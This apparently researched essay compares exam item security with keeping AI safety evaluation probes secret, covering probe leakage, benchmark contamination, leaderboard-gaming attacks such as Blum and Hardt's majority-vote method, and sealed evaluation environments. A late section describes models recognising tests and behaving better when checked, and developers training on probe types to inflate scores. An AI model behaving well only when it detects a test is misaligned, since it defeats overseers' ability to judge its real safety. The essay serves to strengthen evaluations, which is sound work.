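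Continuous testing adds costs for test centres and new software as well as for items. Luecht wrote that fee increases of 200% to 500% over paper tests were not at all uncommon. He also cited a 1996 estimate that adaptive tests need pools four to ten times larger.

### The best items wear out first

Wainer, who worked at ETS, reported in *CATs* that 15% to 20% of an adaptive test's pool commonly supplies more than half of the items people see. The uneven pool in the earlier example is somewhat worse, because its 100 most-used items, a fifth of the pool, supply two thirds of the items people see.

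With 100,000 test takers a year and a limit of 5,000 viewings, a favourite lasts three months and any other item lasts two years. The agency still retires 600 items a year, but 400 of them are favourites. If only one new item in five is good enough to replace a favourite, the agency has to produce 2,000 usable items to replace all 400. At $1,000 per item, this raises the cost from $6 to $20 per test taker. An agency that produces only 600 items will get about 120 good ones, and its test will become less precise as the best items run out.

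Using all items equally often avoids this. The agency would then retire 120 of the best items and 480 of the others each year, the same mix that 600 new items would supply.

Wainer (2000), in *Rescuing Computerized Testing by Breaking Zipf's Law*, argued that a larger pool could not solve the problem by itself. He found that, with the exposure controls of the time, the pool had to grow exponentially for security to grow linearly. If doubling the pool added one step of security, adding three steps would take a pool eight times as large. This fits the simulation described earlier, in which doubling the pool hardly reduced overlap.

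Wainer went further in *CATs* and wrote that costs rise exponentially as test volume grows linearly. That doesn't follow if the agency retires items after a fixed number of viewings, because twice as many test takers then need only twice as many new items. His objection applies to agencies that try to improve security by adding items to a pool while the computer keeps choosing the same few.

### New York's disclosure law

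In 1979 New York adopted a "truth-in-testing" law that made agencies publish used questions. Consumer and civil-rights groups had lobbied for it, according to Education Week (1990). They argued that test takers could learn from their mistakes and challenge wrong or biased answers. The New York State Senate's *Definitions* limits the law to admission tests that people pay to take, so it does not cover licensing exams such as the USMLE.

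The basic rule in the New York State Senate's *Disclosure of test contents* gives an agency 30 days after releasing the results to file the scored questions and answers with the state, where they become public records. Test takers can also get a copy of the questions and their own answers. The agency must keep a file of complaints about its questions, along with its replies, and let anyone see it. Publishing the questions and answers has the advantage of letting outsiders find errors in the answer key.

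The agencies lobbied against the law but began disclosing tests nationwide after it passed. They also offered fewer test dates in New York so they would have fewer forms to disclose. Reuters reported in 2016 that each SAT form cost $1 million, so replacing four disclosed forms a year would cost $4 million.

The Association of American Medical Colleges, which owns the Medical College Admission Test, was the first to challenge the law. Federal judge Neal McCurn ruled in 1990 that the law conflicted with federal copyright law. An appeals court vacated that ruling in March 1991 and sent the case back for trial, Education Week (1991) reported.

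Meanwhile, the College Board, ETS and other agencies had filed their own suit in April 1990. College Board officials told Walsh (1990) that their main aim was to offer the SAT, the GRE and the TOEFL (an English test for foreign students) as often in New York as in other states. The state agreed to a temporary compromise under which the agencies would disclose four of six or seven SAT forms, three of five GRE forms and five of 12 TOEFL forms, and could add New York test dates without disclosing the other forms.

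The compromise broke down in 1995, when the College Board and the GRE Board wanted to disclose less. The agencies told the court that full enforcement would force them to cancel 13 New York test dates in the coming year. McCurn (1995), in *College Entrance Examination Bd. v. Pataki*, found that disclosed questions had lost nearly all their value to the agencies, which were therefore likely to win on copyright. But he also called the law's goals laudable, so his temporary order kept disclosure at the previous year's level of four SAT forms, two GRE forms and five TOEFL forms.

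Computerized tests made the dispute harder to settle. When an agency discloses a paper form, it can no longer use that form. But if everyone who took an adaptive test could get a copy of their questions, 350 tests in a single day would reveal nearly every item in even the unevenly used 500-item pool.

At the New York hearing in May 1994, Kaplan asked ETS to disclose items from the computerized GRE at least twice a year. Kaplan's demonstration later that year strengthened support for a bill clarifying that the law covered such tests, according to FairTest's *Exam Makers Sue To Dismantle Truth-In-Testing*. FairTest argued that disclosure would give all students the access that otherwise only a select group could obtain. ETS could reply that publishing a pool still in use would give everyone the answers. Both arguments support publishing a pool soon after it is retired.

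The law now includes a compromise of this kind, but only for the 1990s. Agencies that gave computerized tests in 1994 had until September 1996 to file the pool in use on 1 December 1994. For the GRE, this was the pool Kaplan had copied, so filing it almost two years later probably did ETS very little harm. Agencies also had to file enough items to fill one paper form for tests given in 1996, two for 1997 and six for 1998.

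Disclosure requirements for paper tests shrank as those tests disappeared. Later in 1995, the court in *College Entrance Examination Board v. Pataki* reduced what the GRE Board had to disclose because the Board was phasing out the paper GRE (McCurn, 1995). The statute now requires disclosure of three or four SAT forms a year if there are at least four regular test dates, but it counts only paper test dates as regular. Read literally, it would require no disclosure of digital SAT forms, though a court might read it differently.

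### When a published bank is safer

The state's expert in the 1995 case, Walter Haney, argued that disclosure does less harm as the number of published questions grows, because students will eventually find it easier to learn the subject than to memorize the answers. Bert Green had made a similar argument about adaptive tests in 1983. Wainer explains it by comparing the question bank to a dictionary given to students before a spelling test, where a student who learns every word has earned the score.

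The evidence for this was thin. McCurn knew of only one study on reusing disclosed questions. It was from 1983 and suggested that the effect of disclosure on TOEFL scores should eventually become negligible. The agencies replied that this was speculation, and that the study concerned only tests that colleges use for placement. Haney himself said he would not recommend reusing disclosed questions without more research. The lack of evidence was enough to decide the motion because the state had the burden of proof, but it doesn't show that a large published bank would fail. The state blamed the agencies for the missing research because they controlled the tests and the data.

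Simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of how large the bank would have to be. Suppose a student can memorize 1,000 answers. If the agency publishes 20,000 items and uses them evenly, the student knows 5% of the test in advance, which adds two percentage points to a score that would normally be 60%. A secret pool of 500 items, also used evenly, gives no one an advantage while it stays secret. But if 20 harvesters copy items from it, a buyer who learns their whole list knows 71% of the test and gains 28 points, while honest candidates gain nothing.

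At $1,000 per item, the published bank would cost $20 million. The same amount would pay for replacing 600 items a year for 33 years, or 3,000 a year for less than seven. Because the bank is already public, the agency would not have to replace items that leaked, but it would still have to replace those that became dated.

Wainer objected that the dictionary argument doesn't hold for an adaptive test, because the test would choose some words much more often than others. If a fifth of the 20,000 items supplied two thirds of every test, students would soon work out which ones to study. Memorizing 1,000 of those 4,000 items would give them 17% of the test.

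A published bank also suits some subjects better than others. A student who learns to spell 1,000 words from a list can spell them in an essay, but memorizing the answers to questions about 100 reading passages doesn't help a student read another one. A very large published bank therefore seems safest for supervised tests of vocabulary, spelling or routine arithmetic, where software can produce many items and learning them is close to learning the subject. The agency must also keep phones out of the room.

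### AI-generated items and variants

AI can also generate replacement items for a secret bank. Von Davier and colleagues describe how Duolingo does this. Experts specify what each type of item should contain, and AI generates the items. Software then checks their length, grammar and spelling. Human reviewers judge whether each item makes sense and tests the intended skill, and they revise or discard weak ones. After a fact check, two reviewers look for content that might be unfair to some test takers. Items that pass go through a trial, and those with satisfactory results enter the bank.

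Duolingo also checks its reviewers by mixing in items it has already rated and looking for people who approve everything. If reviewers reject or rewrite many items, the company treats this as a sign that the generator has a systematic weakness. The test's effective bank size typically falls when a new version comes out, then recovers as new items arrive.

Automation makes drafting cheaper, but most of the later steps still need people. In the example above, every test taker would still have to answer 12 trial items even if drafts were free. The review *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation* mainly covers savings during item construction, so it may include little about the later steps.

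Making variants from one template can reduce the number of items that need a trial. The National Academies suggest that an agency could estimate the properties of such items in advance and skip the trial. If it tried out only one item in ten, each test taker would answer about one trial item instead of 12. This reduction depends on the variants being very similar, but that similarity also makes it easier for someone who has studied a leaked variant to answer the others.

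How well a variant protects a test depends on what the person learned from the original question. Changing the numbers makes a memorized answer useless, but someone who studied a worked solution may still recognize the problem and know which steps to take. This is partly legitimate learning, but it inflates the score if the test is meant to measure whether people can find the method themselves. Changing a few questions about a reading passage protects little, because the person has already read and thought about the text.

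Suppose an agency turns 500 templates into 5,000 items, ten from each, and uses them evenly in 30-item tests, with no template appearing twice in the same test. Twenty harvesters with perfect memories would collect about 11% of the items, but at least one item from 71% of the templates. If studying one variant doesn't help with the others, people who buy the collected items will know about 11% of the next test. If it helps as much as studying the exact item, they will know about 71%, as if the agency had only 500 items. If it helps half as much, their advantage will be equivalent to knowing about 41% of the test.

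There seems to be little direct evidence on which of these figures is closest to the truth. Researchers could test this with a version of Toton and Maynes' experiment in which students study 12 items and then answer variants of them. When an item leaks, agencies can also check their own results to see whether other items from the same template have become easier too, and if so, retire the whole template.

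## Whether the comparison with AI safety testing holds

The case for borrowing exam practice is that test items and AI safety probes are alike. Both are secret and slow to make, and both lose their value when a test taker has prepared for them. Testing agencies have spent decades learning to ration such material, so an evaluator with a few hundred probes should also be able to cap their exposure, rotate them, watch for leaks and retire any that leak.

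The comparison holds only if probes leak, and show signs of leaking, in much the same way as exam items. Three partly secret AI test sets provide some evidence. ARC-AGI, from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, is a series of abstract puzzles. FrontierMath, from the research group Epoch AI, contains very hard mathematics problems. AILuminate, from the benchmarking organization MLCommons, tests how chat systems respond to hazardous requests and is the only safety test of the three. All three reuse the same secret material to test one model after another.

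### What a developer can record

A person leaves an exam remembering only part of it. Even with perfect memories, the 20 harvesters in the earlier example collected only 71% of an evenly used pool of 500 items. A developer can collect every probe used in a test from a single run. Outside evaluators usually reach a commercial model through its API, a service that passes each prompt to the model on machines the developer controls. The full text of each probe must reach those machines before the model can answer, and the developer can keep a copy.

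In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues draw this contrast with the SAT and conclude that AI evaluators must guard their questions even more strictly than the College Board does. They also say that human test takers are unlikely to memorize or widely share test content, but the Chinese schools' booklets contradict this. Their conclusion still stands, because an exact copy of the whole test is a worse leak than any of those booklets.

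An exposure cap does nothing if the evaluator sends every probe in every run, because each probe then has an exposure rate of 1 and any two runs overlap completely. The cap works only if each run uses a sample of the probes, which makes the result less precise. With 100 probes instead of 500, the standard error is 2.2 times as large.

Testers usually protect secret prompts by having the company that provides the model agree not to keep them. ARC Prize requires this agreement from every company whose model it tests through an API. It accepts that some of these tasks may still leak over time, so it calls them "semi-private". The second version of its benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, has 120 semi-private tasks. Another 120 are shared with only a few trusted parties and used only for a competition.

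A model can also leak a probe by searching the web, because its query can contain part of the secret problem. ARC Prize turns off web search for this reason. Epoch AI allows it on FrontierMath because researchers look up papers too, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro apparently solved one problem using a 2011 preprint that the problem's author didn't know about.

In June 2026, Anthropic required all users of its model Claude Fable 5 to let it keep their prompts for 30 days. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on those terms. ARC Prize's *Results* now lists Fable 5 scores for the first two versions of ARC-AGI, so the tests eventually took place.

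No-logging terms reduce the risk, but the evaluator can enforce them only if it finds out about a breach, which is hard to detect from outside the company. If an engineer turns on logging for a day to trace a fault, the probes may end up in a file that somebody later adds to the training data, even if nobody meant to cheat.

An evaluator can avoid all this by running the model itself. That is easy with an open-weight model, whose weights (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download, but most developers of closed models do not want to hand over their weights.

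In August 2026 Google announced a pilot that avoids the problem. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes how external evaluators tested a Gemini Flash Lite model inside a sealed environment in Google's cloud. Cryptographic checks confirm that the evaluator cannot see the weights and that Google cannot see the prompts. The prompts came from secret sets held by MLCommons and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

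If the sealed environment works as described, it is safer than an exam hall, because nobody leaves remembering the questions. But the three authors work for Google, which also runs the cloud. A pilot with one lightweight model also doesn't show that companies will accept the method for their most capable ones. And the sealed environment doesn't prevent leaks at the evaluator's end. The roughly 400 SAT questions that reached Reuters in 2016, for example, came from a person with access to unreleased tests.

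Keeping the probes secret also makes it harder to act on the results. A developer who knows only that its model failed 8% of the probes can't tell what to fix. If the evaluator shows it the failures, those probes are no longer secret.

Government institutes also run tests that depend less on a fixed set of probes. Quartz (2026) reported Anthropic's statement that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and other organizations had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 before launch. None found a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards on any request. This testing resembles an oral exam, in which the examiner thinks up the next question after hearing the last answer. A recording of the test does less harm because the testers can invent new attacks, but results are harder to compare between models.

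### Counting exposure by developer

An exam item's exposure rate counts separate people, most of whom have never met, whereas AI developers submit one model after another. ARC Prize's results page has 38 entries dated between 9 June and 20 November 2026. Half come from Anthropic (seven), Google (seven) and OpenAI (five), and some entries cover several models.

Suppose an evaluator draws 100 probes at random from a set of 500 for each run. Every probe then has an exposure rate of 0.20, the common ceiling for high-stakes exams. After submitting ten models, a developer could have recorded about 89% of the set (1 − 0.8^10), even though the evaluator would still calculate an exposure rate of 0.20. This is the earlier formula for harvesters, with each run treated as a harvester who remembers every item and all ten working for the same company.

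Evaluators can borrow the remedy from exam practice. Testing agencies track each item's exposure within each ability band, and an evaluator can likewise track each probe's exposure within each developer, treating companies that share data as one developer.

Scale AI blocks models from its SEAL leaderboards if they may have seen the prompts through an API, according to Truong and colleagues. They also point out that Scale AI both writes the tests and supplies training data to AI developers, so similar tasks could reach a developer in that data even if the tests stay secret. This weakness has no close parallel at the College Board.

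Repeated runs can inflate a score even if the developer records nothing. Truong and colleagues cite a report that Meta tried 27 versions of its Llama 4 model on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous models, and published only the strongest. Suppose each of 27 versions would pass 80% of all possible probes and is tested on 120 of them. A single score has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the best of the 27 scores will be about 7 points too high on average, by luck. Exam agencies limit retakes, and ARC Prize tells companies that its tests are not a development tool.

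OpenAI's access to FrontierMath shows how unequal exposure can be. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns the original 300 problems. It can see the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a holdout set of about 50. For Tier 4, the later and hardest level, Epoch AI withheld 20 of the 48 problems along with their solutions.

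If OpenAI had trained its models on the solutions, they should do better where it has them. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the results for GPT-5.4 Pro:

| Level | Solved, where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved, held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |

Neither difference is statistically significant, and the two are in opposite directions. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, and five of those were held out. Despite OpenAI's access, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 88% on the revised Tier 4, compared with about 75% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

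These results count against heavy training on the solutions, but a modest advantage could easily go undetected. OpenAI had solutions to 237 of the problems in Tiers 1–3 but not to the other 53, so the difference between its scores on the two sets has a standard error of about 7.6 points, and a real advantage of ten points would usually be missed.

Holding back solutions also works better for mathematics tests than for safety tests. A research-level problem is still hard after you have read it, whereas a safety probe usually has no hidden solution to protect. If a probe asks for help with building a weapon, everyone at the company knows that the model should refuse.

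### Knowing the type of probe

Toton and Maynes' experiment showed that studying a leaked exam item helps mainly with that item. A student who works through ten old exam booklets gains broader knowledge of which kinds of question come up. Such practice is mostly fair, but coaching makes the score misleading when it teaches habits that work only on the test, such as choosing the longest option.

These two kinds of coaching are harder to tell apart with safety probes. Suppose a probe gives an AI agent a routine office task and leaves a file of passwords in view to see whether the agent uses them. A developer that knows about this type of probe can write 5,000 similar scenes and train its model to leave password files alone. The model will then pass secret probes that nobody at the company has read, but it may still use an access key it finds in an error message.

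AILuminate gives developers thousands of examples of what its hidden prompts are like. Its suppliers wrote more than twice as many prompts as the test required, and MLCommons split them into a public practice test and a hidden official test, according to its *Robust Assessment Standard*. Each test has 12,000 prompts per language.

Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) warn in *ARC Prize 2025* that keeping test tasks secret can fail if they are too similar to the public ones. A model trained on enough public material can then do unduly well on private tasks it has never seen. They think this is now happening with the first two versions of ARC-AGI, whether by accident or on purpose.

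Chollet and colleagues draw their evidence from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The test software presents each puzzle as a grid of numbers, without mentioning ARC-AGI or colours. Yet the model's reasoning matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, the colours ARC-AGI uses when it displays puzzles to people. The researchers infer that the model's training included a lot of ARC data, though they can't say how much this raised its score.

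ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026, changed the format to small games whose rules the player has to work out. In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, almost four times the previous record. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* noted that Opus 5, unlike earlier models, was developed after the format became public, and that Anthropic may have trained it on similar games.

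Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, offers a partial check. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, far less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game built from common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that the bad result might be a one-off, since Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite scoring far lower overall. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, though by less. Better general reasoning and practice on the format probably both contributed, but these results can't show how much each did.

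The new format didn't stay difficult for long. OpenAI's GPT-6 reached 99.95% in September, and models from Google and Anthropic passed 97% by early November. Progress on an older format doesn't always carry over to a newer one, though. Inkling 2 Small, a Thinking Machines model, scores 82% on ARC-AGI-2 but under 3% on ARC-AGI-3.

The best reply to this worry is that a safety test should encourage training on the type. If a developer teaches its model to respond well in all twelve of AILuminate's hazard categories, users get a safer model. This is the dictionary argument for published exam banks, and it works as long as the probes cover most of real use. Thousands of prompts can probably cover plain requests for harmful help, but they can't cover rare situations, such as an agent that has a chance to hide its own mistake, where the evaluator can think of only a few types and wants to know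 how the model behaves in the others.

An evaluator should therefore count probe types as well as individual probes. If 500 probes belong to ten equally common types, one run of 30 random probes will usually expose nine or ten types to the developer. The evaluator can hold back whole types, as an exam agency holds back a reserve form.

### Detecting a leak among a few models

Testing agencies can detect a leaked item because most test takers haven't seen it, but they may need hundreds of answers to notice a small leak. An AI safety evaluator may see seven models from one developer in half a year. Running one of them 100 times adds little, because all the answers come from the same model, and if it learned the probe in training, nearly all of them will reflect that training.

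Each model also differs from the last. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* treats a system as a different one after any change that affects how it works from end to end. If the failure rate falls from 10% for a developer's old model to 4% for its new one, the evaluator can't tell from the rates alone whether the new model is safer or has trained on the probes.

An exam agency would suspect theft if scores jumped as they did on ARC-AGI-3, where the record went from under 8% to almost 100% in two months. With AI models, a jump like that can reflect real improvement. Three companies reached the top scores within ten weeks of one another, and one company secretly having a copy of the test would not explain that.

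Sometimes the evaluator can't be sure which model is answering. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* explains that Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5 but additional safeguards, including classifiers, which are programs that screen each prompt. When the classifiers flagged a prompt about biology or cybersecurity, for instance, the user got either a refusal or an answer from the older Opus 4.8. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the company Vals AI measured 93% when it included the older model's answers and 56% when it counted refusals as failures.

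Testing a model together with its classifiers is like letting a stand-in answer some of the questions in an exam. For a safety evaluator, the combination may be the right thing to measure, since users get the whole system. But Anthropic can adjust the classifiers at any time, and the result would then change even though the model had not.

An evaluator has few test takers to compare, but it can partly compensate by asking each one more questions. A student might answer 100 items, while a model can answer 12,000 probes, so comparing results on suspect and secure items can detect much smaller differences for a model than for a person. Suppose a model responds safely to 95% of fresh probes. If the evaluator runs 12,000 old probes and 12,000 fresh ones, the difference has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, so even a one-point advantage on the old probes would stand out. This method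 works on a single model and doesn't require most test takers to be honest.

It can also work with very few questions when the effect is large. Truong and colleagues mention a check in which GPT-4 solved all ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces and none of the ten recent ones. If both groups were equally hard and the model could solve ten of the 20 problems, chance would produce this split about once in 185,000 tries.

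ARC Prize makes a similar comparison between its public and semi-private tasks. Developers can train on the public ones, so if the gap between the two scores shrinks over time, the semi-private tasks may have leaked. But the gap also shrinks when models approach a perfect score, and the best ones now get 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. Luck also affects the gap. ARC Prize verifies an open-source entry on ARC-AGI-2 only if its two scores are within three points of each other, which is fewer than four tasks on the semi-private set.

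Comparisons like these require fresh probes that are as hard as the old ones. Exam agencies check this in their trials. An evaluator could try the probes on older models, or could write one large pool and split it at random, as MLCommons roughly did. Either way, the comparison can reveal only that a model was exposed to particular probes. If the developer has trained the model on that type of probe, results on the old and fresh probes will improve together.

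The lack of test takers also makes faulty questions harder to find. In June 2026 Epoch AI published corrections addressing errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. An ordinary exam trial would catch many such errors, but few people or models could solve these problems. Nearly all of the problems were also secret, so outsiders couldn't check the answers the way students can under New York's disclosure law.

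### Enforcing the rules

Exam agencies can cancel scores and sue thieves. ARC Prize can also remove results if it has reason to believe that someone has targeted its secret tasks, and it can announce the removal and bar the company from future tests. MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* prohibit anyone from publishing unofficial results. Developers have a reason to follow such rules as long as they want the official score.

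OpenAI owned the problems commissioned for FrontierMath, so Epoch AI could not share them with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. Epoch AI also needed OpenAI's consent to disclose the company's involvement, which many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know about. Epoch AI was free to test any model and publish the scores, but a safety evaluator that may have to accuse a developer of cheating should also own its probes and be free to say who paid for them.

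The law didn't protect exams very well either. Kaplan paid $150,000 and admitted no offence, and many of the people who post live questions online are hard to identify. But AI developers are few, well known and have reputations to lose, so penalties should deter them more than they deter professional question harvesters.

It is difficult to prove that a developer trained on secret probes. GMAC obtained a hard drive from Scoretop after winning its case against the site. The evidence against a developer would be on the developer's own servers, and an evaluator could reach it only through a court, an employee who speaks up, or a contract that allows inspections.

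When a government institute tests a foreign company's model, there may be no court that can order the company to open its records, and the company's own government may prefer not to know what they contain. The sealed environment in Google's pilot is most valuable in such cases, because it lets Singapore's institute keep its prompts secret without a lawsuit.

An evaluator can also refuse to test a model if the terms are bad, as ARC Prize did with Fable 5. Refusal puts pressure on a company that wants to advertise a high score, but much less on one that expects to do badly on a safety test and would prefer no result.

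### Models that recognize a test

An exam still works when students know they are being tested, because knowing this doesn't help them solve an equation. A safety probe is more like a driving test because it measures behavior. A model that recognizes the probe may behave better than it otherwise would, just as almost everyone keeps to the speed limit with an examiner in the car.

The colours in Gemini 3's reasoning show that a model can recognize a kind of test from its format alone. The hidden rules that Opus 5 stated before its first move also suggest this. Both models used what they recognized to solve a puzzle, which is not evidence that either behaves better when it thinks someone is checking. But a model that did behave better when checked would need only this kind of recognition, and a scene with a fictional company and an easily accessible password file may be as easy to recognize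 as a grid of numbers.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real situations of some kind. If it recognizes 80% of probes as tests and behaves well on all of those, it will fail only 2% of the probes. If an earlier version recognized half of them, that version failed 5%. The evaluator would record an improvement from 5% to 2%, although the model is as unsafe in real use as before. (Recognition could also have the opposite effect, if a model takes risks because it thinks nothing in the scene is real.)

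Replacing the probes with new ones in the same style would again give 2%. Secrecy and rotation hide a probe from the developer, but the model has to read it to answer, even inside a sealed environment.

More realistic probes, such as ones built from ordinary work tasks, would help. An evaluator can also measure the problem by writing each dilemma in two versions, one plainly artificial and one as realistic as possible. If a model fails 2% of 500 artificial probes and 6% of 500 realistic ones, the difference is about three standard errors, and the artificial set is making the model look safer than it is. Equal failure rates would be less informative, because the model may have recognized both versions.

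## How long a limited set of secret probes lasts

Suppose an evaluator has 3,000 secret probes and sends 300 to each new model from one developer. The developer runs the model on its own machines and can copy everything it receives, so each probe stays secret from that developer only until its first use.

A model that fails a share u of all such probes has a chance of (1 − u)^300 of passing 300 picked at random. When u is 1%, that chance is about 5%, so if the model passes all 300, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%. When a model passes every probe, this bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of probes. One failure in 300 raises the bound to 1.6%, and two raise it to 2.1%.

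The bound covers only the kinds of situation the evaluator wrote probes for, and it assumes the probes are independent. If the 300 probes are 30 scenes in ten wordings each, and the model responds the same way to all ten wordings of a scene, they count as only 30 probes and the bound is 9.5%.

### Single use or random redraws

If the evaluator never sends this developer the same probe twice, the set lasts ten rounds, and each round can give the full 1% bound.

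The evaluator could instead draw 300 probes at random from all 3,000 every time. A given probe has a 0.9 probability of being left out of each round, so after five rounds the developer has seen 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%, of the set. If each probe were used only once, the developer would have seen 50%, but no probe would be repeated. With redraws, about 123 of the 300 probes in the sixth round have been used before. If the developer has trained its model to pass every probe it recorded, only the other 177 provide evidence, and the bound is 1.7%. After ten rounds the developer has seen 65% of the set, and the bound for the next round is 2.8%. An evaluator who keeps no record of past draws will still report a bound of 1%.

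Anthropic and Google have each been adding an entry to ARC Prize's results page about every 23 days. At that pace, ten rounds would last only about eight months.

Smaller rounds make the set last longer, but each one then supports a weaker claim:

| Probes per round | Rounds | Time the set lasts | Bound if the model passes every probe | Chance of catching a model that fails 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
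| 1,000 | 3 | 2 months | 0.3% | almost 100% |
| 600 | 5 | 4 months | 0.5% | 99.8% |
| 300 | 10 | 8 months | 1% | 95% |
| 100 | 30 | 2 years | 3% | 63% |
| 60 | 50 | 3 years | 5% | 45% |

An evaluator who wants twice as many rounds has to accept a bound twice as high. The rounds can differ in size, however, so the evaluator could use six rounds of 300 probes for major releases and twenty rounds of 60 for minor updates, which also add up to 3,000 probes. Running each probe many times may reveal a rare failure without exposing any new probes, but all those runs test the same situation.

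### Several developers

A probe that one developer has recorded is still new to the others if nobody passes it on. If the evaluator retires each probe after using it with any developer, five developers get two rounds each. If it retires probes separately for each developer, each gets ten rounds from the same 3,000 probes. The evaluator then has to keep an exposure record showing which probes went to which developer, on what date and for which model.

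Separate records for each developer also let the evaluator give every developer the same new probes. The number of new probes it has to write therefore depends on how often it tests the busiest developer, not on the total number of tests.

These savings depend on developers not sharing what they record. Suppose developers A and B have each had five rounds, with the probes in a different random order for each. Each has seen 1,500 probes, and together they have seen about 2,250. If they secretly share, A already knows half of its next 300 probes, and the true bound is 2%. Once the evaluator finds out and merges the two records, only about 750 probes are new to both, enough for two and a half rounds between them when each expected five.

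If the evaluator had sent both developers the same probes in the same order, they would have seen only 1,500 between them, leaving enough for five joint rounds. But until the evaluator noticed the sharing, whichever developer was tested second would know every probe in its round in advance. Different orders also make sharing easier to notice, because the evaluator can check whether B does better on the 750 probes previously sent only to A than on those previously sent to neither.

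The safest arrangement is to give A and B separate halves of the set. They then gain nothing by sharing, but each gets only five rounds. Splitting the set seems worthwhile when developers have an obvious way to share information, such as a common owner or a training-data supplier that works for both.

### When the developer sees only scores

A sealed environment, like the one in Google's pilot, hides the probes from the developer completely. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes a design in which the model's weights and the evaluator's prompts travel over encrypted connections into an enclave, a protected part of a computer that keeps its contents encrypted. An evaluator with such a system could send the same 300 probes every time, although the developer would still learn something from each score.

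In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) show how an attacker can use scores alone to climb the leaderboard of a machine-learning competition with hidden yes-or-no answers. The attacker submits many sets of random answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them on each question. After k submissions on n scored questions, the vote beats chance by an amount that grows with √(k/n). In their simulation, 4,000 of 12,000 answers counted towards the leaderboard. The final submission did well on those 4,000 but no better than guessing on the other 8,000.

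A developer submits a model, not a list of answers, so it can't copy this attack directly. But it can submit many variants and keep the one with the luckiest score, as in the earlier example of 27 versions of a model.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a reusable holdout designed to limit this problem. A holdout is test data that the developer does not train on. A program called Thresholdout compares a model's average result on an open set with its average on the secret holdout. If the two differ by less than a threshold (for example, 4 percentage points plus random noise), the program returns only the open result, so the developer learns almost nothing about the secret set. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout result with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. When the budget reaches zero, the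 program stops answering.

With high probability, every answer is close to the true value, even if the developer designs each model in response to all the earlier answers. This guarantee holds as long as the number of models that overfit the open set stays within the budget, the holdout is a random sample of the cases that matter, and the developer can access the holdout only through the program.

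Dwork and colleagues tested this on random data, where no method's true accuracy can exceed 50%. When they used the same ordinary holdout to choose 500 variables and then to score the result, the measured accuracy was 63%. Thresholdout gave a valid estimate.

That experiment used 10,000 holdout records and much looser settings than the proof requires. Under the theorem, an evaluator would need about 4 million probes to get answers within 5 points on ten models, with 95% confidence and a budget of one. An evaluator with 3,000 probes can still use the method, but the theorem's guarantee would not apply.

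Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, is simpler. The program stores each team's best score. If a new submission beats it by a set margin, the program publishes the new score, rounded. Otherwise it repeats the old one, so the team can't learn from small changes in score. The error in the best score is at most proportional to the cube root of log(k)/n, which grows far more slowly with k than the √(k/n) error that the attack produces under ordinary scoring.

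The Ladder also needs a random test sample, and giving each team its own copy of the program assumes that nobody uses several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test cases needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so developers that pool their scores should count as one. The guarantee is again weak for a small set. With all 3,000 probes and ten submissions, the proof shows only that the best score is within about 20 points of the true score.

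When used for safety tests, the Ladder also hides declines. A model that is less safe than its predecessor gets the predecessor's score, even though the decline may be what the public most needs to know. The evaluator could send the developer the Ladder's score and give the exact result to a regulator in confidence.

### Full scores compared with pass or fail

Dwork and colleagues also use a counting argument that gives useful figures for small sets. Each reply can lead the developer to a different next model, so the number of possible sequences of replies limits how many different models the developer could test. Multiplying (1 − u)^300 by that number gives an upper limit on the chance that some model with a failure rate above u passes. Setting this limit to 5% and solving for u gives the bound.

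The table applies this to ten tests on the same 300 hidden probes, where a pass means no failures:

| What the developer learns | Models that could arise | Bound for a model that passes all 300 |
|---|---|---|
| One test only | 1 | 1.0% |
| Pass or fail, stopping at the first pass | 10 | 1.8% |
| Pass or fail, continuing after a pass | 1,023 | 3.3% |
| Exact number of failures | about 2 × 10²² | 17% |

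An evaluator that replies only pass or fail can use the same 300 probes ten times and still make a fairly strong claim. It can't guarantee much if it reports exact scores, though the 17% figure is a worst case that assumes the developer exploits every digit perfectly.

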